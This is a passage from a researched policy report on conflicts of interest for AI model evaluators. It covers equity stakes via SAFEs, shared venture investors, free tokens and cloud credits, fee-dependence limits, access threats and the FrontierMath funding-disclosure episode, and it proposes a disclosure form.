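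The offer uses an uncapped SAFE, so it sets no valuation for the start-up, and neither side knows at first what percentage OpenAI will get. If the SAFE later converted at a company value of $20 million, $2 million would buy 10%, but at $100 million it would buy only 2%. A start-up therefore could not disclose OpenAI's percentage on the day it signed, and a rule that applied only above a set percentage might not cover the deal until the next priced round.

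If an evaluation firm accepted, OpenAI would have a claim on part of a company that might test its models. OpenAI would also supply the tokens for those tests, and Y Combinator would own part of both companies.

A SAFE would probably count as a "financial interest" under the two-way ban in Illinois if a court read the term broadly, because the SAFE gives OpenAI a right to shares and to part of the proceeds of a sale. A developer might argue that it has no interest until it receives the shares. A drafter can prevent this argument by naming SAFEs, options and convertible loans in the definition.

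OpenAI would want a favorable report whether or not it held a stake in the evaluator. If a report moved OpenAI's value by 0.1%, its shareholders would gain or lose $852 million, while its whole investment in the evaluator would be $2 million. But the stake could give OpenAI influence over the evaluator, which might hope for more tokens or worry that other investors would be put off if OpenAI seemed unhappy with it.

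A SAFE gives OpenAI limited formal power. According to Y Combinator's guide, investors who want board seats, vetoes or rights to information usually get them in a priced round. An evaluator could therefore accept the tokens without giving OpenAI any right to see a draft report. The $2 million in tokens could also let a start-up with little cash run far more thorough tests than it could otherwise afford.

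Some investors advised against the deal for other reasons. *Don't Trust OpenAI, "This Is Your Final Warning"* (Liverance, 2026) reports that Jason Calacanis told Y Combinator founders not to give up equity for free tokens, as part of a wider argument that relying on another company's platform is risky. Calacanis invests in start-ups himself and so competes for the same equity. But the risk he describes is greater for an evaluator than for most start-ups, because an evaluator that has to test OpenAI's models cannot reduce it by switching to a different supplier.

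A firm that wants the tokens could pay cash for them, or accept the offer and stop evaluating OpenAI. If it accepts the offer and keeps evaluating OpenAI, it should disclose the SAFE in every report on OpenAI or a competitor.

### Venture investors on both sides

Shared ownership is also common among evaluators that never joined an incubator. Arena, formerly LMArena, runs a public website where users vote on which of two unnamed models gave the better answer. It began as a university project and, in May 2025, raised $100 million in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion.

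Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, whose models all appear in Arena's rankings. Lightspeed, another of Arena's investors, led a $3.5 billion investment in Anthropic in March 2025. Arena also sells evaluation services to developers, so some of the companies it ranks are its customers.

When Arena became a company, it promised that its leaderboard would not favour any provider. That promise has some support because the rankings come from millions of votes by people who do not know which model they are judging, so an investor could not simply ask for a better score. But the company still decides which models enter, how often each one appears and how many unreleased versions a developer may test privately. These choices can affect a ranking without anybody altering a vote, so Arena should publish its rules on them alongside the names of its investors.

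An investor with stakes in several developers also has mixed incentives. Suppose it has $2 billion in one developer and $500 million in another, and a new ranking raises the first company's value by 0.1% and lowers the second's by the same percentage. The investor gains $2 million on the first stake and loses $500,000 on the second. It still prefers the first company to win, but its net gain is only $1.5 million. A safety finding that lowered the value of both companies by 0.1% would cost it $2.5 million. Shared investors therefore matter more when an evaluator reports on a danger common to all frontier models than when it ranks one model against another.

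Goodfire, which agreed to assess OpenAI from the inside, is partly owned by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Anthropic bought its stake in a funding round that Menlo Ventures led and Lightspeed joined, and both firms have also invested in Anthropic. If all three still hold these stakes, they could gain from a report that damaged OpenAI and sent its customers to Anthropic. A disclosure form limited to stakes in the developer being tested would miss this, so it should also cover stakes in the developer's main competitors.

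Irregular, a security firm that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, raised $80 million in 2025 from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia is also an investor in OpenAI. There are few large venture firms, and most of them have wanted a stake in the leading developers. Banning every shared investor would leave commercial evaluators to rely on small funds, donations or their customers' fees, each of which can also create a conflict.

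### What a bad report could cost an incubator

The invented evaluation firm shows how unequal the two stakes can be. Its incubator owns 7% of the firm, worth $1.4 million. Suppose that the incubator also owns 0.6% of an $852 billion developer, worth $5.1 billion, and that the firm is about to publish a serious finding about the developer's new model. If the finding lowered the developer's value by 0.1%, the incubator would lose:

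- $5.1 billion × 0.1% = $5.1 million

This loss is more than three and a half times the value of the incubator's entire stake in the evaluator. Counting only these two investments, the incubator would lose less if the evaluator closed down than if it published. The two losses would be equal if the developer's value fell by about 0.027%.

The calculation assumes that the report would have this effect, which is doubtful. Private companies' valuations change mainly when they sell shares, and many evaluations attract little attention. If the finding had only a 10% chance of lowering the developer's value by 0.1%, the incubator's expected loss would be about $510,000. That is less than its $1.4 million stake in the evaluator, so it would do better to keep the evaluator in business. Losing the evaluator would be the better outcome for the incubator only if the chance exceeded about 27%.

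Hiding a flaw can also cost the incubator money. If the flaw later caused an accident that lowered the developer's value by 5%, the incubator would lose about $256 million. Suppressing the report to save $5.1 million would therefore lose money on average if the chance of such an accident was above 2% and publication would have prevented it. An incubator that understood this might want the evaluator to find the flaw and the developer to fix it.

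An investor with stakes in both an evaluator and the developer it tests might still prefer that nobody else heard about a flaw. A private warning to the developer could prevent an accident without bad publicity lowering the developer's value. The conflict of interest is therefore likely to affect what the evaluator publishes, how strongly it words its conclusions and when it releases them more than whether it looks for flaws at all. The evaluator can protect itself by agreeing on the publication terms before testing begins and keeping its investors out of any later changes.

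### How much control a 7% owner has

An incubator with a strong motive may have no practical way to act on it. A holder of 7% cannot outvote the founders, who usually own most of a young company. If the 7% is still held as SAFEs, it normally carries no votes. Under US accounting standards, an investor is presumed to have significant influence over a company if it holds at least 20% of the voting shares, nearly three times the incubator's stake.

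The audit rules on connected companies would not help much either. The law firm Stradley Ronon (2020) explains that the SEC's definition of an audit client included the client's sister companies, meaning those under common control with it. An incubator that owns 7% of one company and 0.6% of another controls neither, so the evaluator and the developer are not sister companies in this sense.

But an owner with a small stake can still have influence, as the SEC acknowledged when it replaced its 10% test for lenders. Influence can also come from contracts and personal relationships. An investor with a 3% stake and a board seat may be more likely to see a report before publication than one with 12% and no special rights.

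An incubator's influence comes mostly from the help it can give a start-up later, by investing in the next round, introducing customers and recommending the founders to other investors. If it declined to invest again, outsiders might suspect a problem with the company. *The New Deal* acknowledges that most founders join more for the advice, the network and the programme than for the money. A founder who relies on this help might soften a report without being asked to.

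However, an incubator with thousands of companies has little time to follow one evaluator's work and may not know that a report is coming. Trying to interfere would also be a large risk, because one leaked email could damage its reputation with every founder it hoped to fund. A $5.1 million loss is also small for an investor with a $5.1 billion stake. None of the cases described here includes evidence that an incubator or venture firm tried to change an evaluation.

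The incubator's motive and limited power justify disclosure, but not barring the evaluator from the work. Evaluators can easily reduce the remaining risk. Their investment agreements can state that investors have no right to see unpublished findings, and directors appointed by an investor can leave the room when the board discusses a report on one of that investor's other companies.

### What an ownership disclosure should list

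A disclosure rule should measure the investor's share of the evaluator as a percentage, because that roughly indicates the investor's influence. It should measure the investor's stake in the developer in dollars, as with relatives' holdings.

A 10% threshold on the evaluator's side would leave out the invented firm's incubator, which holds 7.1%. A 5% threshold would include it at first. But if each later round again diluted existing holders by 25% and the incubator did not invest more, its stake would fall to 5.3% after one round and 4% after two. Its relationship with the founders might not weaken as quickly. An evaluator should therefore name any incubator that has funded it and still holds a stake, whatever the percentage.

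The table sets out a possible rule. Its thresholds are matters of judgement, and the $10,000 figure was suggested earlier for stakes held through funds.

| Who holds the interest | When to list it | What to state |
|---|---|---|
| A developer the firm tests, or a competitor of that developer | At any percentage | Type of interest, amount invested, percentage if known, and any special rights |
| An incubator that funded the evaluator | At any percentage | Percentage of the evaluator, and any stake above $1 million in a tested developer or competitor |
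| Any other investor | From 5% of the evaluator, or at any percentage with a board seat, a veto or access to unpublished findings | The same details as for an incubator, and the special rights |
| A founder or covered employee with a share in an investor's fund | When their part of the fund's stake in a developer exceeds $10,000 | Name of the fund, name of the developer, and the amount |

The evaluator should calculate the percentages as if every SAFE had already turned into shares. If a SAFE has no cap and the percentage is still unknown, the evaluator can give the amount invested and explain that a later round will fix it as a percentage. Most firms will already have the records for this, since Y Combinator's guide advises start-ups to keep an accurate table of how their SAFEs will convert.

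Investors' stakes in developers are harder to trace, because investors often keep the size of their private holdings confidential. The evaluator should ask each listed investor in writing once a year whether it holds more than $1 million in any of the named developers. If a contract prevented the investor from giving the exact amount, it could answer with a range, such as "over $1 billion". If it refused to answer, the evaluator would name the investor and report the refusal, along with any stake that was already public.

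The firm should update the list whenever it raises money, a SAFE converts or it agrees to test a new developer. The hypothetical firm's current entry would name the incubator, its 7% stake in the firm and its stake of over $1 billion in the developer. It would also state whether the incubator has a board seat or can see findings before publication.

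## Valuing cloud credits, free tokens and free model access

OpenAI offered tokens to Y Combinator start-ups in exchange for a claim on their shares. Evaluators more often receive tokens, cloud credits or model access without giving up equity, so a list of their owners and investors would omit this support. Anyone drafting a disclosure rule has to decide which kinds of support to count and how to value them. The valuation method can determine whether an evaluator is well above or well below a limit on financial dependence.

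### Which kinds of support create dependence

Evaluators depend most on support that only the developer can supply, such as access to the model under test. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), outside evaluators need developers' permission to assess the leading models, but they are valuable partly because they have no commercial or contractual ties to those developers. These two conditions are hard to meet together because permission usually comes with a contract.

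Some of this access has no market price. In an account of two security incidents, METR (2026) lists credentials for unreleased models, models without their usual safeguards, and the hidden reasoning that models produce before answering. The evaluator uses up its free tokens testing the model, so it gains little financially, but it cannot do the work without them.

Tokens for unrelated research are more like a grant. They support experiments that the evaluator would otherwise fund itself or drop, and the resulting papers can attract donors and staff. The evaluator can often switch to another developer's model, unless it has spent years measuring one family of models and wants to continue the series. Tokens for everyday engineering, such as writing code, are easier to replace because several developers sell similar tools.

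Cloud companies give credits to start-ups to win them as customers, and some of them, including Microsoft and Amazon, own part of an AI developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the South African company Lelapa AI used free Microsoft credits to train and test a language model on eight high-end chips. Lelapa was testing its own model, so the credits created no obvious conflict of interest. An evaluator that used the same credits to test OpenAI's models would need to disclose both the credits and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. It could probably move to another cloud company, though the move would take some time.

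A discount has the same effect as a gift. If an evaluator pays $600,000 for tokens that would cost other customers $1 million, the developer has given the evaluator $400,000. An evaluator does not need to disclose a discount that any customer could get by buying the same quantity, because that discount is not support.

### What evaluators and credit programmes disclose

METR states that it takes no funding from AI companies and, alongside this, that it uses its "significant free tokens" for "evaluations, research, and engineering". It says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens. Disclosing both facts together is good practice, because a reader who saw only the funding statement could assume that METR received nothing of value. But METR does not say how much it receives from each company or how it divides the tokens among the three uses.

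In an earlier appeal for donations, METR also listed free model access among its conflicting incentives and said that several developers gave it access for research even when it was not evaluating their models.

Free model credits can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR says it was slow to notice partly because it was not paying for the tokens, so spending had no natural ceiling, and it had no way to set a limit on that key.

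At that rate, a year's use would cost more than $10 million. METR itself may use far less, and the developer might have intervened if the theft had continued. Because an unlimited allowance has no fixed value, a disclosure rule should count the tokens an evaluator uses, not the most it could use. The evaluator should list stolen tokens separately, because it did not benefit from them.

METR's cash funding is much larger. AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* reports that METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026. Spread evenly over three years, that would be about $24 million a year, and free tokens would have to be worth about $2.6 million a year to make up 10% of METR's total resources. Even if the tokens were worth far less, METR could still be unable to test unreleased models without the developers' cooperation.

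Epoch AI's *Funders* gives more detail about money, listing donations of $70,000 or more with the donor, the date and usually the amount. In July 2026, for example, it lists a $600,000 grant for computing from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Epoch AI also lists its projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but not the sums involved, and says it may omit engagements under $30,000.

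The page has no entry for free tokens or credits, so readers cannot tell whether Epoch AI received none or did not list them. Epoch AI promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, but a gift of tokens does not clearly fit either category. If Epoch AI had received its $600,000 computing grant as tokens from a developer instead, a list of donations might not have included it.

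Apollo Research wants evaluators to be paid fairly. Those payments would be invoiced, so anyone calculating an evaluator's financial dependence would have a definite figure to start from. An evaluator that accepts only free tokens can truthfully say it takes no money from developers, even if the tokens save it more than a fee would have brought in.

Developers also run credit programmes for outside researchers, usually on a smaller scale. OpenAI's has offered up to $1,000 in credits, which expire after 12 months. Anthropic's has favoured safety and alignment topics that the company considers a high priority, which gives a developer some influence over what researchers study. A $1,000 grant is unlikely to sway anyone's findings, but a project may need several. IrokoBench, a test of models in African languages, relied on five short-term sources of computing, and Adan and colleagues report that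 the team had to apply for each one separately.

A published evaluation should mention this support in two places. *Audit Cards* (2025), a template for reporting on AI evaluations, has one field for compensation and incentives and another for the computing, time and money available. Free tokens belong in both fields because they benefit the evaluator and affect how thoroughly it could test the model.

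### How medicine and auditing treat gifts in kind

Medical journals have long asked authors about support other than money. The standard form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors covers any support for the manuscript itself, including study materials, and any equipment, materials, drugs, medical writing, gifts or other services that authors have received in the past 36 months. Authors name the giver and can state whether the support went to them or their institution, but they do not have to give its value.

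This makes the form quick to complete and avoids disputes about price. An AI evaluator could answer the same questions in a few minutes. But the form would not distinguish a researcher with $1,000 in credits from an organisation with $1 million, so it suits short-term red-teamers better than the organisations that employ them.

The United States requires drug and device companies to report what they give to doctors and teaching hospitals, and the government publishes the reports in a searchable database called Open Payments. Companies must include gifts in kind and report them at market value. Because the companies do the reporting, the record doesn't depend on doctors remembering to disclose gifts. If AI developers had to publish the tokens they gave to evaluators, readers could compare those figures with the evaluators' own disclosures.

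Under a useful exception in Open Payments, a company does not have to report lending a doctor a medical device for up to 90 days for evaluation. Access to a model for an agreed evaluation is similar, since the evaluator has to use the model to judge it. An AI rule should not copy the system's exemption for discounts and rebates, because that would let a developer charge an evaluator $1 for $1 million worth of tokens and call the rest a discount.

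Financial auditors face stricter rules. The SEC bars an accounting firm from having a direct business relationship with an audit client, or a material indirect one, but allows the firm to provide professional services and to buy the client's products as an ordinary consumer. An evaluator that bought tokens at the normal price would fit the consumer exception, but a free supply worth $1 million would be hard to describe as an ordinary purchase.

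The SEC's restriction also covers business relationships with shareholders who have significant influence over the client. A cloud company that owns a large share of an AI developer could meet that description, so a similar rule for AI might cover credits from the cloud company even if the developer gave nothing. The international ethics code for accountants bans gifts from audit clients unless their value is "trivial and inconsequential". Neither set of rules treats an auditor's access to the client's records as a gift, because the auditor needs those records to do the audit.

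### The 10% and 15% limits on fees

Audit rules also limit how much of a firm's income can come from one client, since a firm that depends heavily on a client may avoid upsetting it. Brundage and colleagues note that the usual limit is 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. In Britain, 10% applies to listed clients and 15% to most others. The international code uses 15% for clients of significant public interest.

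An audit firm that exceeds the international limit of 15% for two consecutive years must consider having an outside accountant review its work before it issues an opinion. After five years, it normally has to step down. These gradual consequences would suit AI evaluation better than an immediate ban, because a young organisation may start with one large client and add others later.

Brundage and colleagues are unsure that either percentage suits frontier AI, because there are so few developers. If an evaluator's only clients were the six US companies in the September 2026 White House accord, and all paid the same amount, each would supply nearly 17% of its fees, which is above the 15% limit. The evaluator would need at least seven equally paying clients to stay below 15%, and at least ten to avoid exceeding 10%.

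They suggest that AI may need a higher threshold but don't propose one. They also note that an evaluator could stay under the limit by working for companies outside frontier AI. That would help a large professional firm with many other customers, but could distract a small team from the models it knows best. An evaluator might also lower the percentage by selling consulting services, which can themselves create conflicts.

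The tests also need adapting for nonprofits. METR charges developers no fees, so a test based on fees alone would show no dependence on developers. A rule for AI evaluators should compare everything a developer supplies, in money or in kind, with the evaluator's total resources.

### How the valuation method changes the result

Suppose the invented evaluation firm has $4 million a year in cash income, not counting money from investors. None of this income comes from the developer, which instead gives the firm tokens for research and engineering. At the developer's published prices, the tokens the firm uses in a year would cost $1 million. The firm could value them in three ways:

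- at list price, they are worth $1 million, so the developer supplies $1 million ÷ $5 million = 20% of the firm's total resources;
- at what the firm would have spent if it had to pay, say $600,000, the share is $600,000 ÷ $4.6 million = 13%;
- at the supplier's cost, say 30% of list price, they are worth $300,000 and the share is $300,000 ÷ $4.3 million = 7%.

The firm therefore exceeds both limits if it values the tokens at list price, only the 10% limit if it values them at what it would have spent, and neither if it values them at the supplier's cost. It reaches the 10% limit at 44% of list price and the 15% limit at 71%. The share also depends on the denominator, and would be 25% if the firm divided the list price by its cash income alone.

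The supplier's cost shows roughly what the developer gave up, but outsiders cannot check it, and it may be very low when the developer has idle chips. The amount the firm would otherwise have spent best measures its benefit, because people use more tokens when they are free. But only the firm can estimate that amount, and a firm close to the limit has a reason to choose a low figure.

The list price is public, so anyone with the token count can repeat the calculation. But the list price often overstates the benefit, and a price change can alter the result without changing how much the firm relies on the tokens. If the developer halved its prices, the same tokens would fall from 20% of the firm's resources to 11%. Still, a rule needs a figure that readers can verify. Overstating a gift does limited harm if crossing the limit leads to disclosure or an outside review, but it would be a serious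 problem if crossing the limit automatically barred the firm from evaluating the developer.

A rule could value free tokens at the developer's published price on the day the evaluator used them. Many developers charge less for work that can wait a few hours, and the evaluator should apply that lower rate where its work would have qualified. For an unreleased model, it could use the price of the developer's most expensive public model until the new one has a price. The evaluator could add its own estimate of what it would have spent if it had been paying, but the published price would determine whether it had crossed the limit.

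Fees and tokens from the same developer should count together. If $300,000 of the firm's $4 million in cash income had come from the developer as fees, the fees and tokens together would make up 26% of the firm's income with the tokens valued at list price, or 14% at the supplier's cost. Testing the two separately would put the fees at 7.5% of cash income and miss much of the firm's dependence on the developer.

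Tokens for the agreed evaluation should not count towards the limit. Otherwise a firm that ran ten times as many tests would appear ten times as dependent, and it could improve its figures by testing less. The firm should still report these tokens on a separate line. The exclusion should cover only the work in the test plan and end when the firm delivers its report, to prevent a developer from relabelling a general gift as evaluation tokens.

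| Support | How to value it | Does it count towards the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Access for an agreed evaluation | Tokens used, at list price where one exists | No, but report it separately |
| Tokens for other research or engineering | Tokens used, at list price | Yes |
| Credits from a cloud company that owns part of the developer | Credits used, at face value | Yes, added to the developer's total |
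| Special discount | Normal price for that quantity, minus the price paid | Yes |
| Access that no customer can buy | No dollar figure; describe it | No, but disclose who can withdraw it |

European rules may be a good place to set a valuation method, since the EU code of practice already treats financial dependence as a threat to independence. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that its AI Office sought expert advice in June on independence requirements for external evaluators. Unless those requirements specify how to value free tokens, two evaluators with the same income and tokens could reach opposite conclusions about whether they are financially dependent.

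### The threat of losing access

A developer can have considerable power over an evaluator without giving it much of value. Suppose the developer gives the invented firm $20,000 in tokens to test an unreleased model. The tokens are about 0.5% of the firm's total resources, far below any limit. But if half of the firm's $4 million comes from customers and donors who want to know about that developer's models, losing access to them could put $2 million at risk.

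Brundage and colleagues describe the fear of losing access as a risk, but do not identify an evaluator that softened a report because of it. Such cases would be hard to detect, because an evaluator could soften a report without any threat from the developer, simply because it suspects that a harsh one would make access harder to get next time.

There is better evidence that developers restrict access in general. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers limiting what evaluators can learn about a model and demanding results on very short deadlines. These restrictions show how much control a developer has over the work, but they do not prove that it is punishing criticism, because they can also protect trade secrets or a launch date.

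Developers also have reasons to keep a critical evaluator. Dropping a well-known organisation such as METR after an unfavourable report would attract attention, and there are few qualified replacements. Signatories of the EU code and developers covered by the Illinois law will also need outside evaluators or auditors. A small or new evaluator has less protection, since few people would notice if a developer cut contact with it.

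When Adan and colleagues assess independence, they treat computing as under an evaluator's control if the provider cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. A philanthropic grant meets this condition, but a provider's free credits meet it only in part. Among the 12 African projects they studied, the only two with high independence were Sunbird AI, which used a grant for computing, and SAfriSenti, which combined its institution's own hardware with rented cloud services. Where African researchers designed a project but did not fully control the computing it ran on, the project reached only partial independence.

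This pattern is weaker evidence than it may seem. The study covers few projects. It also acknowledges that its definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat tests, so part of the result follows from the definition. Independent computing does not always require a large budget. Sunbird's study used only about 20 hours on high-end chips.

A disclosure form should therefore ask evaluators to describe their access as well as give its dollar value. The evaluator would state who can withdraw its access, how much notice they must give, when the access expires and which projects would stop without it. It should also state whether the developer sees reports before publication. In its account of the theft, METR disclosed that it had shared the text with several AI companies and made minor wording changes after their feedback. Readers can then decide whether the review was a routine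 check for errors or a cause for concern.

### Reducing the dependence

The simplest remedy is for evaluators to pay for their tokens. If the invented firm bought the $600,000 worth it needed, it would spend 15% of its cash income and become an ordinary customer. A donor could cover the cost, as Coefficient Giving did for Epoch AI's computing. Paying would work for research on public models, but a developer could still refuse to sell access to an unreleased model.

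Pooled funding would break the link between a particular developer and the evaluator it supports. A 2025 proposal in Tech Policy Press described an AI Assessment Fund that would select and pay evaluators. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution the proposal estimated at about $10 million to $50 million. Even $10 million would cover the invented firm's $1 million in tokens ten times over.

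Developers could contribute credits to such a fund instead of cash, and evaluators would apply to the fund's administrator for them. A critical report would then be less likely to affect an evaluator's next allocation. But a developer's credits normally work only on its own models, and the developer could still close an evaluator's account unless the fund's rules prevented it. Cash is more flexible and keeps its value if the developer raises its prices. A fund that accepts credits should specify how many tokens they must buy.

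A voluntary fund also depends on companies continuing to pay. Kalkar and colleagues cite Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on content. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require developers to pay in advance into a fund that neither developers nor evaluators govern. Part of the money would pay for repeat tests that no funder could veto.

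A compulsory fund would give evaluators more security, but it needs legislation, and its administrator would have great power over which evaluators survived. Brundage and colleagues recommend more research before anyone chooses a payment model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

Public computing can replace some cloud credits. An evaluator can use a government-funded computer to test open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, without asking the developer. This doesn't work for closed models, which run on servers the developer controls. Public programmes may also rely on company gifts. When the United States launched its National AI Research Resource pilot in 2024, Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits and OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety and related subjects.

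Public ownership does not guarantee that evaluators control their tests. In a 2025 exercise run by an international network of government AI institutes, Kenya's institute wrote new tests for fraud and phishing. Adan and colleagues found no record that the institute ran any models itself, and according to the published reports, the exercise's lead ran Kenya's tests. Kenya may have agreed to this division of work, but it would have needed its own access to repeat the tests later. A public programme should therefore give evaluators direct accounts for several years, not just a place in a single exercise.

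Contract terms are the quickest way to protect access to closed models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that clear access rights make it harder for a developer to restrict a review once it has begun or stop evaluators from following up on worrying results. A contract could guarantee a minimum number of tokens, cover retesting after the developer fixes a flaw, and forbid the developer from withdrawing access because of a finding. Kalkar and colleagues would send access disputes to a neutral arbitrator whose decision would be binding. They would also let an evaluator conclude that it had too little evidence to judge, so a developer could not pass by withholding information.

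Such a contract protects only the current evaluation. Adan and colleagues call for multi-year, renewable access, which would give the evaluator less reason to worry about how a report will affect its future work. Developers could reasonably object that they need to close accounts quickly in an emergency, and the theft from METR supports that objection. The contract could allow immediate suspension for a security problem but require the developer to restore access within a fixed period after the evaluator fixes it.

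## Writing, publishing and checking the disclosure

An evaluator can trace and value its interests correctly and still disclose them too late, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. This benchmark is a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced it in *FrontierMath* on November 8, 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had worked on it, and no leading model could solve more than 2% of the problems. OpenAI had paid for the work, but this was not public until December 20, the day OpenAI presented its o3 model and said it had scored about 25%.

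### What FrontierMath's contributors did not know

In January 2025, a contractor on the project posted a complaint titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong. Epoch AI had asked contributors to sign confidentiality agreements and to keep the problems out of emails and online editing tools, but it had not systematically told them who was paying. The contractor believed that even some people named as authors on the FrontierMath paper did not know. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied that it had told some of the mathematicians about funding from an AI lab, without naming the lab.

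According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see the solutions to all but 50 of them. Epoch AI was still preparing those 50 when it published the statement, so it could not have used them to check o3's score before OpenAI announced it. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would still own the 50 problems and see their wording. A company that has the questions can work out the answers with enough expert time.

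Besiroglu also reported a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. Readers asked for a written agreement, but one contributor doubted it would help because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept to it. A developer can still benefit without training on the problems, by testing many versions of a model on them and keeping the changes that raise the score. An OpenAI employee has denied that the problems guided o3's development. Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought o3's score was genuine but would not vouch for it before an independent test.

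Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* that the critic Gary Marcus used those words to describe OpenAI's presentation of o3. The evidence shows that people had to judge the score, and mathematicians had to decide whether to contribute, without knowing about the relationship. It does not show that the score was false.

Epoch AI's accounts of the contract differ slightly. Besiroglu first wrote that the contract prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding source and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch AI later said that it needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, but could have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement and received it only ahead of the o3 launch, so OpenAI controlled when readers found out about the funding.

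The December disclosure was also incomplete. It acknowledged OpenAI's support but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the answers. Epoch AI explained this only after the contractor complained. Disclosure forms should therefore require evaluators to state what a funder receives in return, and evaluators should refuse any contract that lets a funder delay that disclosure.

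Besiroglu apologised and said that Epoch AI should have made openness with contributors non-negotiable. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now states OpenAI's funding and exclusive access on the same page as the scores. For a newer benchmark of unsolved problems, launched in July 2026, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch AI is the sole owner and sells access to the programs that check answers. It names OpenAI as the only buyer at launch but does not give the price.

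### The fields of the form

The form needs a separate entry for each interest. Each entry should name the holder, the developer and every layer between them. It should give the type of interest, its value, and when and how it was valued. It should also describe any in-kind support, any rights over the work or its publication, and what the evaluator did about the interest.

Exact values would be the most informative, but they expose private wealth and go out of date quickly. The form could use these bands for personal holdings and for investors' stakes in developers:

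- $10,001 to $50,000
- $50,001 to $250,000
- $250,001 to $1 million
- over $1 million, up to $10 million
- over $10 million, up to $1 billion
- over $1 billion

The hypothetical lead evaluator's $25,000 stake falls in the lowest band. It would still be in that band if the developer's value had risen by half since the fund's last report, making the stake worth $37,500. Narrow bands at the bottom also preserve the incentive to get accurate figures from a fund manager. If the manager refuses to provide them, the lead evaluator must count the full $100,000, which falls in the next band up.

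A value band does not show how much the stake matters to the person who holds it. Accounting firms have generally treated an indirect holding as immaterial if it is below 5% of the person's net worth. The form could ask whether a stake exceeds that level, but publishing a yes would reveal an upper limit on the person's net worth. For example, someone who answers yes about a stake of at most $50,000 must be worth less than $1 million. So the answer should go only to the evaluation organisation.

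The form therefore needs a confidential copy and a public one. The confidential copy would name the funds, give exact amounts and identify any relative who holds an interest. The public copy could give amounts in bands and describe a spouse's shares as belonging to the lead evaluator's household. Some specialists will object to publishing even a band, and an evaluation organisation may lose a few of them. Organisations have a weaker claim to privacy than individuals, so the public copy should give exact figures for the free tokens they receive and their investors' percentage stakes.

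The table shows the completed public form for the fictional evaluation firm, using the figures from the sections on funds, incubators and credits. In this example, the incubator has no board seat and cannot see unpublished findings.

| Field | Lead evaluator's fund | The firm's incubator | Free tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Lead evaluator | Incubator | Evaluation firm |
| Chain | Lead evaluator, venture fund, developer | Incubator owns 7% of the firm and part of the developer | Developer supplies the firm directly |
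| Developer | The developer under test | The developer under test | The developer under test |
| Type | Interest in a private fund | Shares in both companies | In-kind support |
| Value | $10,001 to $50,000 | Over $1 billion in the developer | $1 million a year, or 20% of the firm's total resources |
| Valuation date and method | September 30, 2026; fund manager's percentage | September 30, 2026; incubator's written answer | Past 12 months; tokens used, at list price |
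| In-kind support | None | None | Tokens for research and engineering; a further $20,000 in tokens for this evaluation |
| Rights over the work | None | No board seat; no access to drafts | Developer can withdraw the research tokens, but not because of a finding |
| Action taken | Disclosed; a colleague with no stake checks the scoring | Disclosed; investment agreement bars access to drafts | Disclosed; contract guarantees access for this evaluation |

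The lead evaluator's index fund, with its $840 exposure, appears only in the confidential copy. The firm's 20% figure excludes the $20,000 in tokens for the evaluation itself.

### Where readers will see it

The evaluation report is the best place for the full public form, because people who read the findings will have it in front of them. Many others will see only a score in a developer's system card or a news story. The evaluator's contract should therefore require the developer to print a short disclosure wherever it cites the result. For the invented firm, it could read:

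*The lead evaluator has $10,001 to $50,000 in the developer through a venture fund. The firm's incubator has over $1 billion in the developer. The developer gives the firm free tokens worth $1 million a year.*

Publishers can repeat a short disclosure when they report a score. Our World in Data, which republishes FrontierMath results, mentions OpenAI's funding in its description of the benchmark and notes that OpenAI's models are among those tested. Epoch AI cannot require every journalist to do the same, but it has made the information easy to copy.

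A public register would let readers compare evaluators and see whether the same investor backs several of them. It could be a page on each evaluator's website until a regulator or industry body runs a shared one. But few readers of a system card will look up a register, so it should supplement the statement in the report.

Every version of a disclosure should be dated and remain available. Epoch AI's original FrontierMath announcement now includes an undated acknowledgement of OpenAI and an undated conflict of interest statement. A reader today could easily assume both were there in November 2024. A line such as "added December 20, 2024" would prevent the mistake.

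### When to file

The evaluator should collect the disclosure forms before it signs a contract or anyone gets access to the model, while it can still change the team or decline the work. It should also tell outside contributors who is paying and who will see their work. The form should ask about interests held at any time in the previous 12 months, so that people still have to disclose a stake they sold the day before completing it.

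The evaluator should update the form just before publication, because an evaluation can last for months. During the work, covered people should report new purchases within a few days. PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), one of the largest accounting firms, gave its partners and managers five days to do so, according to Financial Planning's *Funds Advised to Review Accountants*.

After a funding round or stock-market listing, the evaluator should recalculate the stake within 30 days, which gives fund managers time to reply, and publish a new entry if the value band or type of interest has changed. But if the venture fund hands out shares, the lead evaluator should report them immediately.

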